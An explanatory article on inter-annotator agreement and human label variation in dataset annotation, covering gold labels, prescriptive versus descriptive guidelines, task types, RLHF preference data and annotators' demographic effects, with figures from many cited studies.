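# Agreement and disagreement among annotators: when labels should match and when their differences are informative

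## What annotators do and why their labels are compared

Data annotation means labeling data to train or test a computer system. An annotator, usually a person but now sometimes a language model, looks at an item (a comment, a photograph, a chatbot's answer) and chooses a label for it. When the label is a score, researchers often call the annotator a rater. Many projects show the same item to several annotators, who regularly choose different labels. Researchers then measure inter-annotator agreement, which is the extent to which annotators give the same labels to the same items.

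Researchers disagree about what a low agreement figure means. For decades, most people who built datasets treated it as a fault to fix. More recently, some researchers have argued that two annotators can both do the job properly and still label the same item differently, and that the dataset should keep both labels.

### How a labelling project runs

Suppose a team wants a filter that finds hateful comments on a website. It first decides what the labels are for, how much it can spend and who will do the labelling. The annotators could be crowdworkers from an online marketplace, contractors with labelling experience, or experts in the subject. The team then chooses the labels, in this case "hateful" and "not hateful", and writes guidelines that tell annotators how to choose between them. Social scientists call these guidelines a codebook. Guidelines for crowdworkers often fit on one screen,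 while those for a complex linguistic task can run to many pages.

In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend that the work then proceed in a loop. A few people, often the project's own managers, try out the guidelines on a small pilot sample, which ideally contains as many awkward cases as possible. Once the pilot runs smoothly, the annotators label the real data in batches. After each batch, the team can check the labels by measuring agreement, mixing in items whose answers it already knows, or having someone inspect a portion by hand. If the batch falls short, the team retrains annotators, rewrites the guidelines or sends items back. After a large change to the guidelines, it may have to relabel earlier batches too.

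After annotation, many items have several labels, but most training and testing methods need one. The team can compute a pooled label, most simply by majority vote, or use adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the item or an expert decides. The result becomes the gold label, which later users of the dataset treat as correct.

Actual practice is less consistent than this. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. Of those 314, roughly a fifth mentioned a pilot study, slightly fewer mentioned training the annotators, and about half reported some measure of agreement. Among datasets that needed to combine several labels into one, a third used majority voting, and for 46 percent the paper gave no method. These figures cover only what the papers reported, so some teams may have done more. Klie labelled all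 the papers without a second annotator, in several passes and over 100 hours, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own.

### What the labels are for

The team with the website wants a classifier, a program that assigns one of the labels to comments nobody has read yet. During training, the program predicts a label for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer to the gold label. If the gold label is a plain majority vote, a comment that split five annotators 3 to 2 normally counts as much as one on which all five agreed.

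Chatbot developers collect a different sort of label, for which annotators read two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that it confines preferences to a single dimension. If three raters like a gentle answer and two like a blunt one, there is no obvious way to represent the second preference in a single score.

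Developers also use labels to test a finished system. They hold back some labelled items, run the system on them and count how often its output matches the gold label. When the items are free-written answers, they may use an automated grader, a language model that scores the output of other models, and compare its scores with human scores.

Mistakes in the key distort every result that depends on it, and well-known keys contain many. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8 percent of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 6.1 percent in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, where the task is to find names in text. The estimate is 23.9 percent for TACRED, which covers relations between such names. It is as high as 30 percent for GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels, though some of the labels counted as wrong may be sincere judgments by readers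 who interpreted the text differently.

### One comment, five annotators

Suppose a comment on the website reads "These people should all go back where they came from." Three annotators mark it hateful and two mark it not hateful. The majority label is therefore "hateful", and a classifier that answers "not hateful" is marked wrong, even though two of the five annotators gave the same answer. Whether that is fair depends on why the annotators disagreed, which can't be determined from the vote count alone.

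Labels may differ because an annotator in a hurry made a mistake, such as reading only half the sentence or hitting the wrong key. The team should correct that label.

The guidelines may have caused the disagreement. They define hate as an attack on people for their nationality, race or religion, but don't cover comments that name no group. Three annotators assumed that such a comment counts as hate, and two assumed that it doesn't. Correcting only this label would achieve little, because the annotators will disagree again on the next such comment. The team has to add the missing rule and recheck the comments it affects.

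The annotators may also have lacked context. They saw the comment without its thread, and "these people" could have meant refugees or visiting football fans who had just wrecked a pub. The remedy is to show the thread or let annotators answer that they cannot tell.

Or the annotators may have understood all of it and disagree because they have different values. Three of them consider a demand that immigrants leave hateful in itself, and the other two consider it a harsh political opinion. More context won't make them agree. The team can keep both labels, or it can decide whose judgement, or which written policy, the filter should follow. That decision is about the filter's purpose, and it is better for the team to make it before labelling starts.

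Splits like this are common on contested subjects. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five American crowdworkers label each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not offensive. All five agreed on a little over 40 percent of the tweets, and about 28 percent split 3 to 2. A random sample of tweets would probably show fewer splits, because the researchers drew theirs from discussions of Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, and took two-thirds of it from tweets on which five automatic classifiers had disagreed. The workers were divided on the tweet "Amen! Enough of this crap!", which is plainly angry but not at anyone in particular.

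Few of these splits look like carelessness. The researchers had included a tweet with a known answer in every group of five, and they discarded the group if the worker mislabelled it. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, later had a trained linguist assign a likely cause to 1,518 of the 3-to-2 tweets. The linguist attributed 996 to the annotators' own attitudes and sensitivities, 302 to ambiguous wording, 218 to missing information and 2 to sloppy work. These proportions are rough because the linguist worked from the text of the tweets without interviewing the people who had labelled them, and the scheme had no category for unclear guidelines. The share of sloppy work would surely have been higher with looser screening.

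### From repeatable coding to human label variation

The habit of comparing labels comes largely from content analysis, a branch of social science that studies newspaper articles, broadcasts or speeches by sorting them into categories. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes five people who read newspaper articles about an election and rate how strong each article makes the challenger look, from sure loser to likely winner. If the ratings depend on who did the reading, researchers learn something about the readers but little about the articles. If the five agree, a different group with the same instructions could probably have produced the same data.

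So agreement was evidence that a procedure could be repeated, whether or not the labels were true. This argument holds only if the annotators work separately from the same instructions and similar people could be found elsewhere.

Researchers in language technology adopted the practice in the 1990s. Earlier work on the structure of conversation had rested on researchers' own readings of some examples, which others accepted if they sounded plausible. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, found that newer papers did report agreement, but in ways that nobody could compare. She urged the field to adopt a chance-corrected measure from content analysis, which accounts for the matches that random labelling would produce. She repeated the older argument that if people cannot agree on the judgements behind a result, nobody has a chance of replicating it. *A Corpus-Based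 Investigation of Definite Description Use* (1997) soon applied the measure and, following Carletta, used content analysts' cut-offs for good reliability.

Over time, people also came to treat agreement as a sign of the labels' quality, which is a bigger claim. Annotators can agree because they all follow the same bad rule. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting high agreement. Their procedure was repeatable, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series, and few viewers would have recognised the result.

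Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged the underlying assumption that each item has one correct label. They listed it first among seven "myths" of annotation, followed by the belief that disagreement is bad. Their evidence came from a task in which annotators named the relation between two highlighted terms in medical text. One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". Another stated that when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Readers can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it, and the annotators disagreed on the label.

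Aroyo and Welty interpreted the split as a measure of how clearly the sentence expresses the relation. They proposed asking about 15 people per sentence, recording how many chose each relation, and giving unclear sentences less weight in training and testing. They noted that in the usual practice, more than 90 percent of items often had only one annotator, so most unclear ones went unnoticed. They also screened out workers who constantly disagreed with everyone else. Their claim that "there is more than one truth for every example" went beyond their evidence, since their own sentence about typhus treatment produced no disagreement.

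By 2022 researchers were studying differences between annotators' labels under names such as "human uncertainty", "contested labels" and "hard cases", often without reading each other's work. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the name that has since caught on, "human label variation", and preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. Plank takes a milder position than Aroyo and Welty, holding that a single gold label makes sense where people largely agree, for instance on whether "learn" is a verb or whether an image contains a bird, but often fails on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. However, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, mention image-labelling work in which people differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

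Plank also separated variation from plain mistakes, and Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) defined both in *VariErr NLI*. An annotation error is a label that an annotator assigns for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction. Human label variation occurs when annotators assign different labels to the same item and each has a valid reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues see no conflict between removing errors and keeping variation, provided someone can tell them apart, which takes more than counting votes. In the website example, the slip is an error and the clash of values is variation. The unclear rule is harder to classify because both readings of it were reasonable, so neither label is an error, but the team does not want to preserve an ambiguity in its own guidelines.

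Criticism of the single gold label has become more common and more blunt. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works and traces a shift from filtering out disagreement to training models that predict it. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review research from 2020 to 2025 and call the idea of "ground truth", the labels that developers assume to be correct, a fallacy that turns human disagreement into technical noise.

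There are still good reasons to follow the older tradition. Some crowdworkers click at random to get paid, and collecting several labels per item and checking their agreement is a cheap way to catch them. But according to Fleisig and colleagues, the same check can also flag reliable annotators. An annotator who belongs to the group under attack may see an insult that the other four miss, and so appear unreliable.

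Researchers who keep the disagreement need a way to identify careless annotators without relying on agreement. Once honest annotators may differ, low agreement no longer shows that anyone did bad work, and high agreement is no longer the goal. Fleisig and colleagues think the newer approach will see only limited use until such methods exist. They consider one method promising, which is to include control items that no reasonable person could disagree about.

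## Deciding whether the task has one answer, a rule to apply, or many opinions

Before it hires annotators, the team with the website has to decide what would make a label correct. The label "hateful" can mean that a comment breaks the site's policy or that it upset the person who read it. Teams can easily skip this decision because the label looks the same in both cases.

In a factual task, each item has a correct answer that does not depend on who labels it, such as the number of bicycles in a photograph. In a rule-based task, annotators apply a written standard, whether or not they agree with it, and a label is correct if it follows from that standard. In an opinion task, annotators give their own judgement, so different answers can all be valid.

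The same level of agreement means different things in these tasks. Low agreement on a factual task means that some annotators are wrong, or that the items contain too little information to determine the answer. High agreement shows only that the labelling can be repeated, which is how content analysts interpreted it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call this reliability and distinguish it from validity, which is whether the labels are correct.

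Low agreement on a rule-based task means that annotators are misapplying the standard or that the standard has a gap. High agreement doesn't make the standard a good one, because it only means that annotators read it the same way. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team couldn't settle whether to label an exchange broken up by interruptions once or three times, so they switched to labelling longer stretches of text to raise agreement. But a sexual remark repeated three times in one stretch then counted only once, even though repetition affects how listeners see a woman.

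On an opinion task, high agreement means these annotators share a view, perhaps because nearly everyone does or because the project hired similar people. Low agreement means their views differ or some weren't paying attention, and the agreement score can't distinguish between these causes.

Kraus and Kroll use a similar scale, taken from the communication researchers Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. At one end is "manifest" content, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document. In the middle is content that guidelines can define well but that still leaves room for reasonable disagreement. At the other end, annotators must draw on their own background and beliefs, for example to identify sexist language, and Kraus and Kroll would keep the annotators' disagreements. That makes sense for a team that wants to know what people find sexist, but a company with a written policy on sexist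 language needs annotators to apply the policy. The kind of task therefore depends on what the team wants the labels for, not just on the subject.

### Questions that sort a task

A good way to start classifying a task is to ask what would show that a label is wrong. If a recount or a sharper photograph could show it, the task is factual. If showing it would require citing a written policy, the task is rule-based. In an opinion task, an annotator can still misread the item or hit the wrong key, but nobody can show that a sincere answer is mistaken.

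The team should also ask whose judgement settles a dispute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements train chatbots. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and then the designers are free to overrule them. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the designers agree to follow. According to Coyne, agreement is a sensible check on annotators who stand in for the designers or report on facts, because there is a standard for them to converge on. It is not an appropriate check on annotators who report a community's beliefs or represent the public, since a community may really be divided. A team running an opinion task therefore also has to decide whether the answers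 will inform its decisions or bind them.

Finally, the team should ask what the model will do. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that collecting labels for plain facts and having a computer apply the rule afterwards gives different results from asking people whether the rule was broken. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a policy for forum comments, and collected 2,000 images or texts for each. For every item, they asked 20 crowdworkers only whether each of three features was present, such as whether a dog was large. If a worker ticked any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another 20 workers saw the rule itself and judged whether the item broke it.

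The workers who saw the rule found fewer violations in all four settings. On an average item, the share of workers whose labels indicated a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of this difference could come from how the features were combined, since a worker who ticks features generously has three chances to produce a violation. But the workers who saw the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often. This comparison is imperfect, because those workers ticked the features after giving their verdict and may have made the two match.

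Telling the first group the item's setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. Fleisig and colleagues think that people asked about a violation consider the consequences of finding one, such as punishing someone over a dress code. Models trained on the feature labels found more violations than people did in all four settings. The rules were fictional and nobody was punished, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real policies. Still, a team whose model will decide who has broken a rule should ask its annotators whether the rule was broken.

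### Four tasks, sorted

Counting cells in a microscope image is a factual task, because each cell is either there or not, so differences between counts reflect error rather than opinion. In *Evaluation of a commercial AI-assisted cell counting software for dopaminergic neurons*, three people counted nerve cells in the same images three times, a week apart. For one mouse, the expert counted 248, 246 and 246, and one of the less experienced counters got 232, 234 and 250. The software returned 261 every time, which was higher than every human count. Its consistency doesn't show whether it or the people were right.

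Even counting may need a rule. In *Development and Validation of a Histological Method to Measure Microvessel Density*, observers counted blood vessels in stained tumour tissue, and their counts of colorectal samples differed widely. After discussing the worst cases for two hours, they agreed to count every stained object, however small, except suspected immune and tumour cells, and to count connected objects as one. Such a rule makes the number of vessels a factual question rather than one with several reasonable answers, although some cells remain hard to identify.

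Enforcing a platform's hate speech policy is a rule-based task. An annotator who finds the policy too strict, or not strict enough, still has to apply it. When two annotators disagree, the text of the policy settles it, or the people who wrote it do if the text is unclear. Such policies can be very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

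Small changes in wording can change the kind of task annotators are doing. "Does this comment offend you?" is an opinion question. "Would most people find this comment offensive?" is a factual question about other people, and a survey could show the answer to be wrong. "Does this comment break our rule on offensive language?" is a rule-based question. A team that wants opinions should therefore say so plainly, as the instructions in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) do. Annotators rated how far a text expresses its author's opinions, on a scale up to 100. The instructions told them that "no text has a single correct numerical subjectivity rating" and that the project wanted several different assessments. However, the project planned to train its model on the averages, and an average of 50 looks the same whether everyone chose 50 or half chose 0 and half chose 100.

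Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is harder to place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of such choices, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with between three and five annotators for each pair of answers. They set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators still preferred different answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned likely causes, often more than one per pair. These causes came up most often:

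| What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Opinion |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Opinion |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% | Opinion |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Factual |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Rule-based, if the developer has a policy |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% | Rule-based, if the developer has a policy |
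| What an unclear request meant | 20% | 22% | None until someone settles the meaning |

A single choice between two answers can combine all three kinds of task. One annotator rejects an answer because it contains a false claim, another because it is longer, and a third because it gives advice that a chatbot shouldn't give. The data record only which answer each person picked. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, and when three of them classified the same new examples, they agreed only moderately.

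Developers have run this task in different ways, as Coyne points out. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. A team at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In some of its instructions, OpenAI asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without saying whether to judge by company policy, the public's standards or the annotator's own. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why agreement on these tasks is often low.

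Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. People who know the subject could mark false statements, and a representative group could say what is offensive. Coyne would leave style mainly to the designers, because the product is theirs. On that view, annotators asked "which tone is better?" should apply the company's taste rather than give their own opinions. A company that wants to know what its customers like would treat the question as an opinion task instead.

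Splitting the overall question into separate ones costs more, and someone must still decide how much a false statement counts against a pleasant tone. But with a single overall question, each annotator makes that decision privately instead.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

In the best-known advice on this decision, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two ways to run a task on which people hold different but valid beliefs. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the computer processing of human language.) Prescriptive annotation turns the task into a rule-based one by discouraging annotators from using their own judgement and asking them all to apply one belief, set out in the guidelines. Descriptive annotation treats it as an opinion task and encourages annotators to use their own judgement,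 so that the dataset records what each of them believes. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general. A social media company that has to enforce a policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to model different beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive ones.

Prescriptive annotation lets a team specify how its model should behave. When annotators disagree, the team can correct either the labels or the guidelines. Because the guidelines state the belief that the labels should follow, outsiders can read it and object.

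The rule is hard to write down. Guideline writers need to know the subject and the data, and they cannot foresee every item. They also have to choose whose belief to encode, and they may overlook the views of the people the abuse targets if they don't consult them. Annotators need training and time to consult long guidelines, and they use their own judgement wherever the guidelines have a gap. Some biases persist even where the guidelines are explicit.

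Descriptive annotation works like a detailed survey. It can show which comments divide people and which groups see them differently, and developers can use the individual labels to train models or to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision. But someone has to decide whose beliefs to sample, and a fair picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that recruited 641 annotators for only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from a mistake, and a team that needs a gold label has to discard the variation it collected.

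Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against guidelines that are too vague to impose one belief but don't invite personal opinions either, which they say had been the norm. Under such guidelines, some annotators will try to follow a rule and others will give their own opinions, leaving the labels in "an undesirable middle ground without a clear downstream use". A low agreement score won't help to fix the labels afterwards because, according to *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), standard agreement measures do not show whether the cause was error, opinion or unfinished guidelines.

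Their own evidence suggests this is less common than their warning implies. They reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged that only two clearly fit neither camp. One gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but these included whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag", which invites a personal answer. The other gave a brief definition that depended partly on what the writer seemed to intend. Four more fit one camp only moderately well. The selection was small and not random, so it can't establish what is typical.

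### What detailed guidelines changed

Röttger and colleagues illustrated the contrast with an experiment on 60 crowdworkers in the UK. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups, each with ten men and ten women, and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from the dataset with the brief definition. The researchers chose only posts on which its three original annotators had split 2 to 1, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against.

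The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told that the researchers wanted their own opinions. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", was asked to set personal feelings aside, and received a link to detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition, which said that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or a person for belonging to one.

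In the descriptive group, average agreement was 73.9 percent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The kappa is low because one label was much more common than the other, and random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 67 percent agreement. The prescriptive group had 93.7 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The control group, which saw only the short definition, had 72.5 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.15.

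The difference between the prescriptive group and the other two was far larger than chance would explain. The control group's result is more useful for planning a project. Its workers were given a definition and asked to be objective, yet they agreed no more than people giving their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Evidently, a one-sentence definition and a request for objectivity aren't enough to make a task rule-based. The high agreement in the prescriptive group also makes it unlikely that carelessness caused most of the disagreement in the other groups, since the researchers recruited all three in the same way, though detailed guidelines may have made people a little more careful.

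The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people applied one standard consistently, not that the standard reflects the right view of hate speech. Annotators could have reached the same kappa using equally clear guidelines under which half of these posts, or almost none of them, counted as hateful. Collecting more labels under the same guidelines won't show whether the standard is a good one. The figures also come from one set of guidelines and 200 posts that people had already disagreed about, so a random sample of posts would probably show a smaller gap.

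### Objective and subjective items

This advice is harder to follow when a task is neither clearly objective nor clearly subjective, as many aren't. Annotators can reasonably disagree even in part-of-speech tagging, the marking of each word as a noun, a verb and so on, which seems about as objective as language work gets. In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Plank, Hovy and Søgaard had people with degrees in linguistics tag newspaper text, conversations and tweets without guidelines for the difficult cases. The annotators disagreed about much the same things in all three, such as whether "social" in "social media" is an adjective or part of a noun, and whether "his" in "his car" is a pronoun or a determiner, like "the".

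The researchers then searched a *Wall Street Journal* collection for words that had different tags in matching contexts, and asked three linguists with doctorates whether each tag was plausible. Only about 20 percent of the conflicting tags were errors. Finally, they gave ten hard examples to nine linguistics lecturers and professors, who disagreed about eight of them.

Both tests made it easy to count a disagreement as real, because "plausible" is a weak requirement and one dissenter among nine is enough to break unanimity. Most words also caused no trouble. But the result shows that expertise alone won't produce a single answer for "social media". A project can get one by adopting a convention, as the people counting blood vessels did. Plank and colleagues advise against this, because a model trained on the labels then learns one linguistic theory as if it were fact. That may be acceptable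 to someone who only needs a consistent tagger.

Conventions don't always remove the need for judgement. *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora* (2025) concerns links that a text leaves unstated, as when "the door" belongs to a house mentioned a sentence earlier. The annotators had detailed guidelines but still had to rely on their own understanding of how the things in the text were related. Fleisig and colleagues argue more broadly that no clear set of tasks is free of disagreement. The work they cite includes studies in which people repeatedly disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another.

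Even opinion tasks contain items on which nearly everyone agrees. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries where people differed strongly about the harm of sexually explicit language, but in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Disagreement can also be greatest on borderline items. Kraus and Kroll imagine a classifier that separates opinionated religious statements from factual ones. They expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence about the most peaceful religions is opinionated. A sentence that pities some men and ends in "Bless them!" should divide annotators, because it is hard to say whether it is religious at all.

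The decision may have to be made item by item. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* that items be sorted by two properties. An ambiguous item lacks information that readers need. For example, a threat to "take out" a "bitch" could refer to a woman or a dog. A "polyphonic" item has a clear meaning but allows several valid judgements. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people differ on whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. An item can have both properties or neither. An open demand to exclude a group from society has neither.

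Sorting every item by hand into one-answer, rule-based and opinion items would be slow, and people would disagree about the sorting too. A more realistic plan is to choose one kind for the whole task and let annotators flag exceptions. For example, a team enforcing a policy could let them mark comments that the policy doesn't cover, and a team collecting opinions could single out comments so extreme that a dissenting label probably means the annotator wasn't reading. The objections to the objective/subjective distinction apply mostly to treating it as a fixed property of whole tasks, but a team still has to decide what will count as a correct label.

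### When nobody knows the answer

A question can have a single true answer even when annotators disagree and nobody can tell what it is. When two doctors disagree about a blurred scan, the patient still either has a tumour or doesn't. Similarly, the writer of the website comment had somebody in mind when writing "these people", even if annotators who can't see the thread don't know who.

Harvey and colleagues use "impossibility" for cases where the item contains too little information to determine the label. They distinguish it from ambiguous instructions and from subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. They also point out that annotators who don't know the right answer can still rule out some wrong ones. For example, a person who can't name the species of a tree in a photograph can still see that "strawberry" is wrong.

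When annotators disagree, a useful test is to imagine that they could have any further information they wanted. If some fact could show that one of them is mistaken, the item has an answer and they are uncertain about it. If they would still disagree after learning every relevant fact, either the question isn't specific enough or their values differ. "Is this dog large?" isn't specific enough, and setting a minimum weight for "large" would fix it. People may disagree about "Is it hateful to want immigrants to leave?" because their values differ, however carefully the question is worded.

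When annotators split 3 to 2 on a matter of opinion, the split roughly estimates the share of people who hold each view, and asking more people from the same population will improve the estimate. If they are judging an unknown fact, the split instead measures how people interpret the evidence. Adding annotators may not reveal the fact, since the same blurred scan may mislead a thousand more people in the same way.

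Mistaking one situation for another can also cost annotators their wages. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and rejected large numbers of annotators without paying them. If the instructions were ambiguous or the items unanswerable, replacement annotators would have disagreed just as much.

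## Choosing the annotators and the number of labels per item

Once the team with the website has decided what makes a label correct, it can look for people who can supply such labels. Annotators on a factual task need the knowledge or skill to find the answer, and annotators on a rule-based task need training in the rule. For an opinion task, the team has to define the population whose opinions it wants and then sample annotators from it.

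### Experts, trained annotators and samples

It isn't always obvious how much expertise a factual task demands. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment in which untrained annotators did no better than chance at telling human writing from the output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, although many people would expect to recognise machine-written text. Expertise can also come from living in a place, and residents are the experts on what a phrase means in their neighbourhood. Xu and Jurgens mention research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

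When labels must follow a set of rules, people without training tend to answer a different question from the one the rules pose. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A diverse group of crowdworkers and in-house experts who write their company's rating guidelines both rated every conversation. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of conversations. In 4 percent the expert chose "safe" and the crowd "unsafe". In the other 30 percent the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", so a company that relied on the crowd to enforce its own safety policy would have let those conversations through.

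Expert annotators can't make up for a gap in the codebook. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team separately labelled 90 items from the abstracts of astronomy papers. The codebook used the standard "substantially resolved" but didn't specify how strictly to apply it. The non-expert applied it more loosely, and the paper attributes the disagreement partly to how sceptical each reader was. Another expert would also have had to decide for themselves how strictly to apply it.

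For an opinion task, the team has to define the population more precisely than "the public". It might want the views of the site's users, all adults in a country, or the groups that hateful comments attack, and each requires different recruitment. The team also has to choose between a proportional sample, which matches the population's make-up, and a balanced one, which includes enough people from small groups to compare them with large ones.

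Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Americans in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They recruited 123 people, then removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial, and nearly half belonged to Generation Z, the youngest band. About a third of their ratings were "unsafe", but this is not an estimate of American opinion unless the groups are reweighted to match their shares of the population. The design is better suited to comparing groups, because everyone rated the same 350 conversations, so no group received a harsher set.

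### How an annotator's background affects labels

An annotator's background has its clearest effects when an item concerns their own group or politics. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) summarises a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated texts in African American English as more toxic. A team therefore can't correct for the difference by adding a constant to these annotators' scores. An earlier study by Larimore and colleagues found that annotators of different races gave different ratings to particular material, including racial slurs and police brutality. Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic.

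Some groups also agree more among themselves than others do, although the ranking depends on the measure. In the DICES data, Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, while White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed labels from about 650 people who judged whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist, with six people labelling each tweet. Gender and age made no significant difference. But the odds that a Latino annotator would call a given tweet sexist were 0.46 times those for a comparable White annotator, and people with only a high school education had 0.63 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree. Annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe.

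These estimates are hard to interpret separately. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White ones (a less certain estimate), which, taken alone, suggests greater sensitivity to sexism. Multiplying this by the estimate for living in Africa, however, gives a Black annotator there about 0.3 times the odds of a White European. Language may also have affected the labels, since only about a quarter of the people who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking countries.

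Labels varied about six times as much between tweets as between annotators with the same demographic traits. The paper attributes 8 percent of the variation to demographics, but this overestimates their effect, because the 8 percent is all the variation left after accounting for tweets, individual annotators and languages, including random error.

### Why a group average says little about one person

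Other researchers have found weaker demographic effects, or none. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the effects depend on the task, and that on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, demographic traits don't consistently explain the differences.

Whether demographic differences appear can also depend on the method of analysis. In an earlier analysis of Reddit comments, offensiveness ratings differed by annotators' age, gender, race and education. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the ratings with a separate baseline for each annotator, so that one unusually strict person would not count as evidence about a whole group. No demographic trait then had a clear effect by itself, and the same was true of a hate speech dataset. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed modest ones.

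Combinations of traits still mattered. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, but among liberals the effect of age was reversed. These differences can cancel out when averaged over everyone, making age look irrelevant.

Inferring one person's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, for example, but this need not be true of any particular White annotator. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to test whether group membership helps a program predict each person's labels. Giving the program the annotators' real gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and assigning people to random groups worked just as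 well. The program had already learned from each person's other labels, which might have made the group information redundant. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose labels the program had never seen. Across five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved the predictions.

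Recruitment still matters despite these results, because a trait that is nearly useless for predicting individuals' labels can still decide the majority label. Suppose 60 percent of a site's older users and 40 percent of its younger users consider a comment hateful. Guessing a user's answer from their age would be right 60 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Yet the majority label would be "hateful" in a large panel of older users and "not hateful" in a large panel of younger users.

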